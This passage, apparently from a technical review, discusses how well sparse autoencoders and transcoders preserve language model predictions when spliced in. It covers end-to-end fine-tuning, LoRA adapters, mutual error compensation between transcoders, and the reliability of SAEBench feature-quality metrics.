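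The fine-tuning cut the loss rise by 20% to 50%. In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where all SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, fine-tuning matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half the time. With 20 active features it did worse, and the SAE had not fully converged. With 160, training on reconstruction error alone already matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training.

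That last result suggests that the large gains on GPT-2 small came partly from a weak baseline. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which tends to shrink every feature's activation. The last result came from TopK SAEs, which don't have this penalty. The models and the amount of training also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

Karvonen then tried cheaper corrections. One placed a low-rank linear map after a trained SAE:

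$$y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$$

$U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, so the map can adjust the output in only a few directions. The map achieved roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole SAE, as did a small two-layer network in the same place. Adding either one to an already fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further gain. A rank-2 update to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half the gain from full fine-tuning.

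He interprets this to mean that SAEs trained on reconstruction error share a source of error that is easy to correct, and that all these methods remove it. The gains don't add up when the methods are combined, which supports his interpretation but doesn't identify the error. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict a good part of SAE error. This is also consistent with a shared source, but nobody has shown that the predictable part is the error these methods remove.

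The linear correction also puts a limit on what a lower loss rise can mean. Substituting $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$ gives

$$y = (I + UV)W_{\text{dec}}\, f + (I + UV)\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

which is an SAE with the same encoder and a slightly different decoder. On every token, exactly the same features are active at exactly the same strengths. So more than half of the improvement is available without detecting anything new in the activations. This is a real improvement in the approximation, since the decoder now writes something the later layers can use better, but it is no evidence that the SAE has found more of the model's features. The effects of fine-tuning on benchmarks of feature quality are in fact mixed.

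### Changing the model to suit the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark froze the SAE and trained the language model instead, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$, so that the layer computes $Wx + ABx$, and trains only $A$ and $B$. They minimised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

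Fifteen million tokens of this training closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap on the Gemma Scope SAEs. Gemma 2 2B had an original loss of 2.476 nats. With a TopK SAE, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours, including the time to train the SAE, while end-to-end training took 243 hours to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues note that they hadn't tuned the end-to-end learning rate and that those SAEs may not have converged after more than a week. On Llama 3.2 1B, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than the adapted model.

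The Gemma Scope result shows that the loss gap can shrink without any improvement in the SAE's reconstruction. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU activations, and adapters placed before such an SAE could change how many features are active, so Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after it. The SAE therefore received the same activation and produced the same output as before, leaving its reconstruction error unchanged. The loss gap still fell by up to 55%, because the later layers had learned to make better use of the SAE's imperfect output.

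Adapters before the SAE can also compensate for what it fails to represent. If the SAE drops some information because none of its features represents it, an adapted earlier layer could learn to write that information along directions the SAE does represent. The spliced model would then predict better, but the features involved would no longer mean what they meant in the original model.

Whether this counts as fidelity depends on which model the researcher wants to understand. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that if someone is going to run a model with an SAE in it anyway, adapting that model brings it closer to the original. Its predictions do get closer, but an account of how the adapted model reaches them applies to the original only if the adapters changed little else.

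The evidence on this is mildly reassuring. Over 500,000 tokens, the adapters brought activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original model's. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers, which suggests a simple local correction. With the SAE removed, the adapted models scored close to the originals on general benchmarks, although Gemma 2 9B dropped from 70.0% to 68.8% on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.4 points on each score. The adapters lowered the loss on average but raised it on 37% of tokens.

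Adapters probably compensate much more when several SAEs are in place. Seven SAEs at once gave Llama 3.1 8B a loss of 7.83 nats, and adapters trained with all seven in place lowered it to 2.78. With three SAEs and adapters, the loss was 2.45, lower than the 2.60 for a single SAE without adapters. The SAEs were the same with and without adapters.

For a single SAE, changing the model seems unnecessary. Karvonen found that on Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

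### Transcoders that correct one another's errors

Replacements that train together can compensate for each other even if the language model stays fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their four-layer model by replacing all four MLPs with transcoders trained on the KL divergence of the output. They trained one group under the clean-input protocol, in which every transcoder reads the original model's activations, and one under the error-propagating protocol, in which it reads the spliced model's. In a third group, each transcoder trained with the other three MLPs intact. The transcoders had 8, 16 or 32 active features. These are the loss rises in nats:

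| Training | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with error-propagating inputs |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One at a time | 0.13 to 0.19, one at a time | 0.56 to 0.99, all four together |

A rise of 3 nats cuts the typical probability of the true token to about 5% of its original value. So the same transcoders that looked excellent under one protocol were nearly useless under another. If each had closely approximated its own MLP, the protocol would have made little difference.

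Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first MLP should add 5 units along some direction and its transcoder adds only 4. If the second transcoder is trained on error-propagating inputs, it can learn to add one extra unit when its input is 4. The final sum is then right and the loss stays low, but a clean input of 5 would be unlike anything the second transcoder received in training. If it is trained on clean inputs instead, its input doesn't show the shortfall, but it can still learn which activations usually lead to one and add the missing unit then.

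Part of the damage could arise because inputs with errors are unfamiliar to transcoders trained on clean inputs, which might fail on them even without having learned to compensate for each other. The transcoders trained one at a time were also trained only on clean activations, and had no other transcoders to compensate for. Used together, they raised the loss by at most 0.99 nats, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 for the clean-input group. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the failure.

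The low scores point the same way. If small errors at different layers were unrelated, their KL divergences would roughly add up. For two replacements that change the logits by $\Delta z_1$ and $\Delta z_2$,

$$KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\Delta z_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\Delta z_2) + \text{Cov}(\Delta z_1, \Delta z_2)$$

with the variances and covariance taken under $p$. Four transcoders with an average rise of 0.13 to 0.19 nats each would add up to between 0.52 and 0.76. The ones trained separately came fairly close to that, at 0.56 to 0.99. The best clean-input group raised the loss by only 0.18 in total, about as much as one separately trained transcoder does alone. Such a low total suggests that the covariances are negative, meaning that the errors partly cancel. The comparison is rough, because the original MLPs also react to an error upstream in ways that clean-input transcoders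 can't.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how similar transcoder features are across runs with different seeds, and the results fit those on GPT-2 small. They matched each feature with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means identical directions. The average was 0.81 for transcoders trained on reconstruction error and 0.44 for those trained on the output. They are unsure how much weight to give this, since a network might have many equally good decompositions.

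Bushnaq and colleagues ran the experiment as a control for their own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into subcomponents, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their method raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better than this when they were tested under the protocol they were trained on. Clean-input transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for the weight decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say a faithful method should be expected to do worse in this comparison, because a replacement optimised for one pattern of errors will do better on that pattern.

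Their method also had an advantage in training. It switches random subsets of subcomponents partly off across random subsets of the weight matrices, so its training included conditions like those of all three tests, whereas none of the transcoders was trained on a mixture of protocols. The results therefore show that training on the output under a single protocol produces brittle transcoders, but not that transcoders have to be brittle.

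### Telling approximation from compensation

A smaller increase in loss reflects a better approximation when the replacement still works after the rest of the model changes. If a model has several replacements, restoring some of the original layers tests this. Restoring any layer should reduce the added loss if each replacement approximates its own layer. But if the replacements rely on each other, restoring one layer removes an error that another replacement had learned to cancel, and the predictions can get worse.

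Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used this test in a 28-layer model. Their transcoders had an easier task than usual, because each one ran beside an MLP from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and supplied only the difference between that MLP and its counterpart in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length. They trained the transcoders to minimise the KL divergence, the distance between activations, and what they call a bridging loss. To compute the bridging loss, they run the replacement layers up to some point, feed the result into the original layers, and measure the KL divergence of the output. They also start with the original layers and switch to the replacements, and they add up the results over all the switching points.

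With the bridging loss, replacing the first few layers, the last few or a single one always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all 28. Without it, the activations stayed close to the original model's, but the KL divergence under partial replacement increased substantially. This counts against using activation distance, the kind of evidence Chen and colleagues offer, as the only check for compensation. A small difference in activations can lie in directions that the original layers are sensitive to but the replacement layers have learned to tolerate.

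The test is partly circular because the bridging loss trains on many of the same mixtures. Replacing one layer in the middle of the model is the fairest part of the test, because it involves switching from original layers to a replacement layer and back, and the bridging loss covers only mixtures with one switch. Researchers can try only a small sample of the $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) possible mixtures.

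An SAE trained alone in an unmodified model has no other replacements to adapt to, but training on the model's output can still lead it to use the later layers in ways the original activations never do. Outputs with reduced norm, large errors in later layers and features that change with the seed are warning signs. Large errors where the SAE is inserted are ambiguous, because the SAE may have dropped something the model doesn't use. The swap that Braun and colleagues made at layer 10 can settle this, because a KL divergence near zero means the original model hardly used the component that the SAE gets wrong. If the divergence is large but splicing in the SAE raises the loss only slightly, the spliced model must be getting the missing information, or its effect on the predictions, in some other way.

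## What the scores say about the quality of features

A replacement SAE or transcoder can leave a model's predictions almost intact and still have features that nobody can interpret. Researchers train SAEs and transcoders for their features, so they need to know whether a smaller increase in loss comes with better features.

### Perfect scores without new features

An SAE or transcoder can get a perfect score by copying what the model already has. For an activation with 768 entries, an SAE could use two features per entry, one for positive values and one for negative, and rebuild the activation exactly. An MLP already has the form of a transcoder, with its neurons as the features, so a transcoder with the MLP's own weights would reproduce its output exactly, using 3,072 features in GPT-2 small. Both copies would have a loss rise and a KL divergence of zero, but researchers would learn nothing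 new from them, because single neurons are what they already found hard to interpret.

The copies do badly on L0 because nearly every entry or neuron is active on every token. *SAEBench* includes a baseline of this kind, principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations by the directions in which they vary most. With all its components, PCA reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about the number of entries in the activation, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope features scored much higher than PCA components or MLP neurons on a test of how well a language model could describe each one.

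The infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe reconstructs perfectly with one active feature per activation (an L0 of 1), but no real SAE comes close to this limit. If the activations of GPT-2 small could point in any direction, an SAE with one active feature would need more than $10^{767}$ features to keep every error below a tenth of the activation's length.

Extra width helps even at ordinary sizes. When $k$ of $n$ features are active, the choice of active features can carry up to $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits. For 80 active features, that is 564 bits with 4,096 features and 885 bits with 65,536, not counting how strongly each one is active. This is one reason a fair comparison needs equal width as well as equal L0.

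### What L0 leaves out

The same L0 can mean different things in different architectures. A TopK SAE has exactly $k$ active features on every token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the $k \times B$ strongest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer. In a ReLU SAE, L0 also counts weak activations that TopK would set to zero.

Gao and colleagues found signs that many of these weak activations are spurious. They described each feature of their GPT-2 small SAEs with short token patterns that could include wildcards, then tested the patterns on new text. At the same width and a similar L0, the share of a feature's activations that the patterns predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly more false positives.

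L0 also doesn't reflect how often each feature fires. An SAE with 80 active features per token has the same L0 whether all 80 vary with the text or 30 of them are always active. In a skip transcoder, L0 excludes the direct linear path, however much of the MLP's output that path supplies.

An SAE can lower its L0 by making a feature worse. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If the "short" feature's decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can leave the "starts with S" feature off and produce the same output with one active feature instead of two. The loss stays the same and L0 falls, so the SAE looks better on a plot of fidelity against L0. However, the "starts with S" feature now fails to activate on "short", an exception that someone interpreting the feature would not expect. *SAEBench*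 calls this feature absorption and measures it directly.

### The SAEBench comparison

*SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven architectures, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They reconstruct the residual stream in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, and all of them trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The suite has eight metrics:

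| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the spliced model predicts text, relative to zero-ablation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and use the description to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, can classify texts by a known concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often specific features take over part of a general one |
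| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about an entity without changing others |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender, for example |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

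The clearest disagreement between loss recovered and the other metrics comes from Matryoshka SAEs. These train nested sets of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the features outside it. With sets of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, for example, the training loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}_{1:2048}\|^2 + \|x - \hat{x}_{1:8192}\|^2 + \|x - \hat{x}_{1:32768}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (Implementations add a term to keep features from going unused.) If "starts with S" is in the smallest set and "short" is not, the general feature has to be active on "short" for the smallest set to reconstruct it well. This discourages absorption, but it uses up an active feature that the full SAE could have used elsewhere. That probably explains part of why Matryoshka SAEs lose some fidelity at equal L0.

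On Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 features, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing in the usual range of L0. But on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. The rankings of other architectures also differed between metrics. Gated SAEs did better on loss recovered than "p-anneal" SAEs, which use a different sparsity penalty, but consistently worse on absorption. ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered but were the best at classifying texts from a single feature when L0 was above 200.

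The metrics also gave conflicting results as SAEs got wider. Wider SAEs generally scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, but they had worse absorption in every architecture (only slightly worse for Matryoshka SAEs) and lower SCR scores in most. Gao and colleagues, using their own feature metrics, had found that wider SAEs were generally better. Both results can be right, because Gao and colleagues' probing test uses the single feature that best matches a concept, and a wider SAE has more features to choose from.

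*SAEBench* reports these results as plots and rankings, without correlation coefficients between loss recovered and the other metrics. A coefficient over the whole set would be hard to interpret because raising L0 tends to improve loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption together. These scores could therefore correlate even if fidelity and feature quality were unrelated at any fixed L0.

### How reliable the feature metrics are

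A disagreement between loss and a feature metric is informative only if the feature metric works. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used three methods to test six evaluations from *SAEBench*, which he co-wrote.

One researcher ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. For one feature, the standard sparse probing score varied by 1.2% of its average. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.035 for the gap to be reliable. With sae-probes, a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, a gap of 0.004 was enough. TPP with ten deleted features had an average score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010, so most differences between two SAEs would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

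Next he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions, so he could check how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones and whether each metric ranked the SAEs in the same order. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features the SAEs were large enough to learn. TPP with ten deleted features had a correlation of about zero. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten deleted features and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an SAE with the true features built in.

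The third test scored SAEs throughout their training on Gemma 2 2B. When TPP deleted 50 or more features, its scores fell as training went on. SCR scores also fell in many settings. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

The KL divergence and cross-entropy loss after splicing appear only in this third test. Chanin gives no figures for how much they vary between seeds or how well they track true features. The artificial activations don't come from a language model, so there are no next-token predictions to measure. For four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, he divided the spread between their average scores by the fluctuation between checkpoints:

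| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| KL divergence after splicing | 10.4 |
| Cross-entropy loss after splicing | 8.4 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| RAVEL (combined score) | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

The spliced metrics distinguished these SAEs more clearly than any feature metric did. This may be partly because two of the SAEs had 50 active features and two had 100, a difference that fidelity metrics detect easily.

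The spliced metrics did less well on a second set, in which all SAEs had 100 active features and differed only in how many nested widths they sampled at each training step. Differences between the designs accounted for 16% of the variance in the spliced loss and 12% in the KL divergence, compared with 39% for reconstruction error. Chanin treats values between 10% and 20% as weak evidence of a real difference. His calculation counts improvement during training as noise, so the measured percentages are somewhat too low.

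A metric can be stable across training seeds and still rank the wrong SAE first. In this second set, the design with one sampled width had the best KL divergence under all three training seeds, while the design with two sampled widths always had the best sae-probes score using five features. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics with a usable signal was 0.44 in the first set and 0.08 in the second, so the rankings barely agreed for SAEs of similar design. These coefficients are rough because each set compares only four designs.

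The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because two of the five metrics they led on were SCR and TPP. They had no SCR advantage in Pythia-160M. In a March 2025 summary of *SAEBench*, its developers call Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on sparse probing, where the scores are close together. The other two metrics are RAVEL, whose combined score varied little between seeds, and absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. Matryoshka SAEs probably do separate some concepts better, but the evidence is narrower than a lead on five metrics suggests.

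### Shuffled and random replacements

Damaged SAEs show which part of an SAE each metric tests. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each feature was active on the same text as before but wrote another feature's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and nearly the same L0, about 125. These are the scores on a reduced set of tasks:

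| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when features are active, so shuffling the decoder had no effect on their scores. A splicing test would almost certainly expose the shuffled SAE, because the SAE's output is a sum of the wrong directions. The copy of the model's own neurons has a perfect splicing score, but its features are hard to describe. The two kinds of test detect different faults, so an SAE needs to pass both.

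The random SAE scored 0.744 on sparse probing, which is high for an untrained SAE. Chanin cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, which reports that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. His own random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one on all six evaluations, so the outcome seems to depend on how the random baseline is built.

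Another control trains the SAE normally but on an untrained language model. *SAEBench* compares SAEs trained on the final version of Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on the same model before any training. The untrained model's SAEs had the lower KL divergence, because an untrained model's predictions carry almost no information for a bad reconstruction to destroy. When the KL divergence was scaled against zero-ablation, the trained model's SAEs scored much higher. They also did much better on sparse probing, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. A small KL divergence in nats is therefore little evidence of a good SAE unless the site matters to the model's predictions.

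### Feature scores after fine-tuning on KL divergence

Fine-tuning is a more direct test because it reduces the loss increase an existing SAE causes. Karvonen used the method from the previous section to fine-tune *SAEBench* SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 15 million tokens, then ran the benchmarks again.

After fine-tuning, ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. The changes in TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and unlearning. Chanin considers SCR and TPP unreliable. If they are excluded, fine-tuning seems to have helped ReLU SAEs and had little effect on TopK SAEs or made them slightly worse.

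Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve, because they start with worse reconstructions and their sparsity penalty shrinks feature strengths. The sparse probing gain means that fine-tuning changed the ReLU SAEs' encoders, since a change to the decoder alone can't affect that metric. The low-rank correction he tried amounts to a change in the decoder, so it wouldn't change sparse probing or automated interpretability scores.

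SAEs trained end to end from the start are stronger evidence that feature quality can differ even when loss is similar. Their spliced loss was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, but they did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. Karvonen suspected that the cause was training on neighbouring tokens, which resemble each other, instead of shuffled ones. He tested this by fine-tuning TopK SAEs with 2 or 32 sequences per batch and found only insignificant differences, though a short fine-tuning run may not show what happens over a full end-to-end run.

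He also says the benchmarks may be at fault. Features score higher on them when they match concepts people can name, but a model's own representations may be more entangled. End-to-end SAEs could then be more faithful to the model and still score worse, and the benchmark results can't rule this out.

### Whether an SAE can be useful despite a large loss

Some researchers argue that practical tasks are a better test than the compute-equivalent score, but that depends on which part of the SAE a task uses.

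Detecting a concept requires only the SAE's encoder, which reads the activations of the unchanged model, so the model's loss does not rise. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs on 61 classification tasks by finding the single feature that best predicted each label. SAEs for GPT-4 beat individual entries of the residual stream on this test, even though the largest of these SAEs had a low compute-equivalent score. An experimenter who edits features can also avoid most of the rise in loss by adding the reconstruction error back.

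SAEs have done worse than simpler methods in some tests of these uses. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which logistic regression outperformed probes on SAE features, including when data was scarce or labels were noisy. He also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that prompting steered models better than SAEs did. On RAVEL, *SAEBench* reports 0.87 for a method trained directly on the task, while two Gemma Scope SAEs scored about 0.70 in Chanin's repeated tests. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, because the supervised methods need labelled examples.

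The increase in loss matters more to someone tracing how a model reaches an answer. Karvonen points out that such an analysis has to include the reconstruction error as a separate component, and that this error is often among the most important contributors to the result. The information in that error remains unexplained, so a smaller increase in loss could make the explanation more complete even if no feature became easier to interpret.

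Task accuracy with the replacement in place would test this more directly than average loss. None of the eight *SAEBench* metrics measures accuracy with an unedited reconstruction substituted into the model. RAVEL comes closest, because the model completes prompts about cities and Nobel laureates after an edited reconstruction replaces one token's activation. But a wrong answer could come from either the edit or the reconstruction error.

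Karvonen cites 2025 work in which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP in a model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. The resulting model matched the original's output in only about 50% of cases, even for fairly simple behaviours. Replacing a single site should do less damage, but this result shows that an explanation built only from features can be a poor match for the model it describes.
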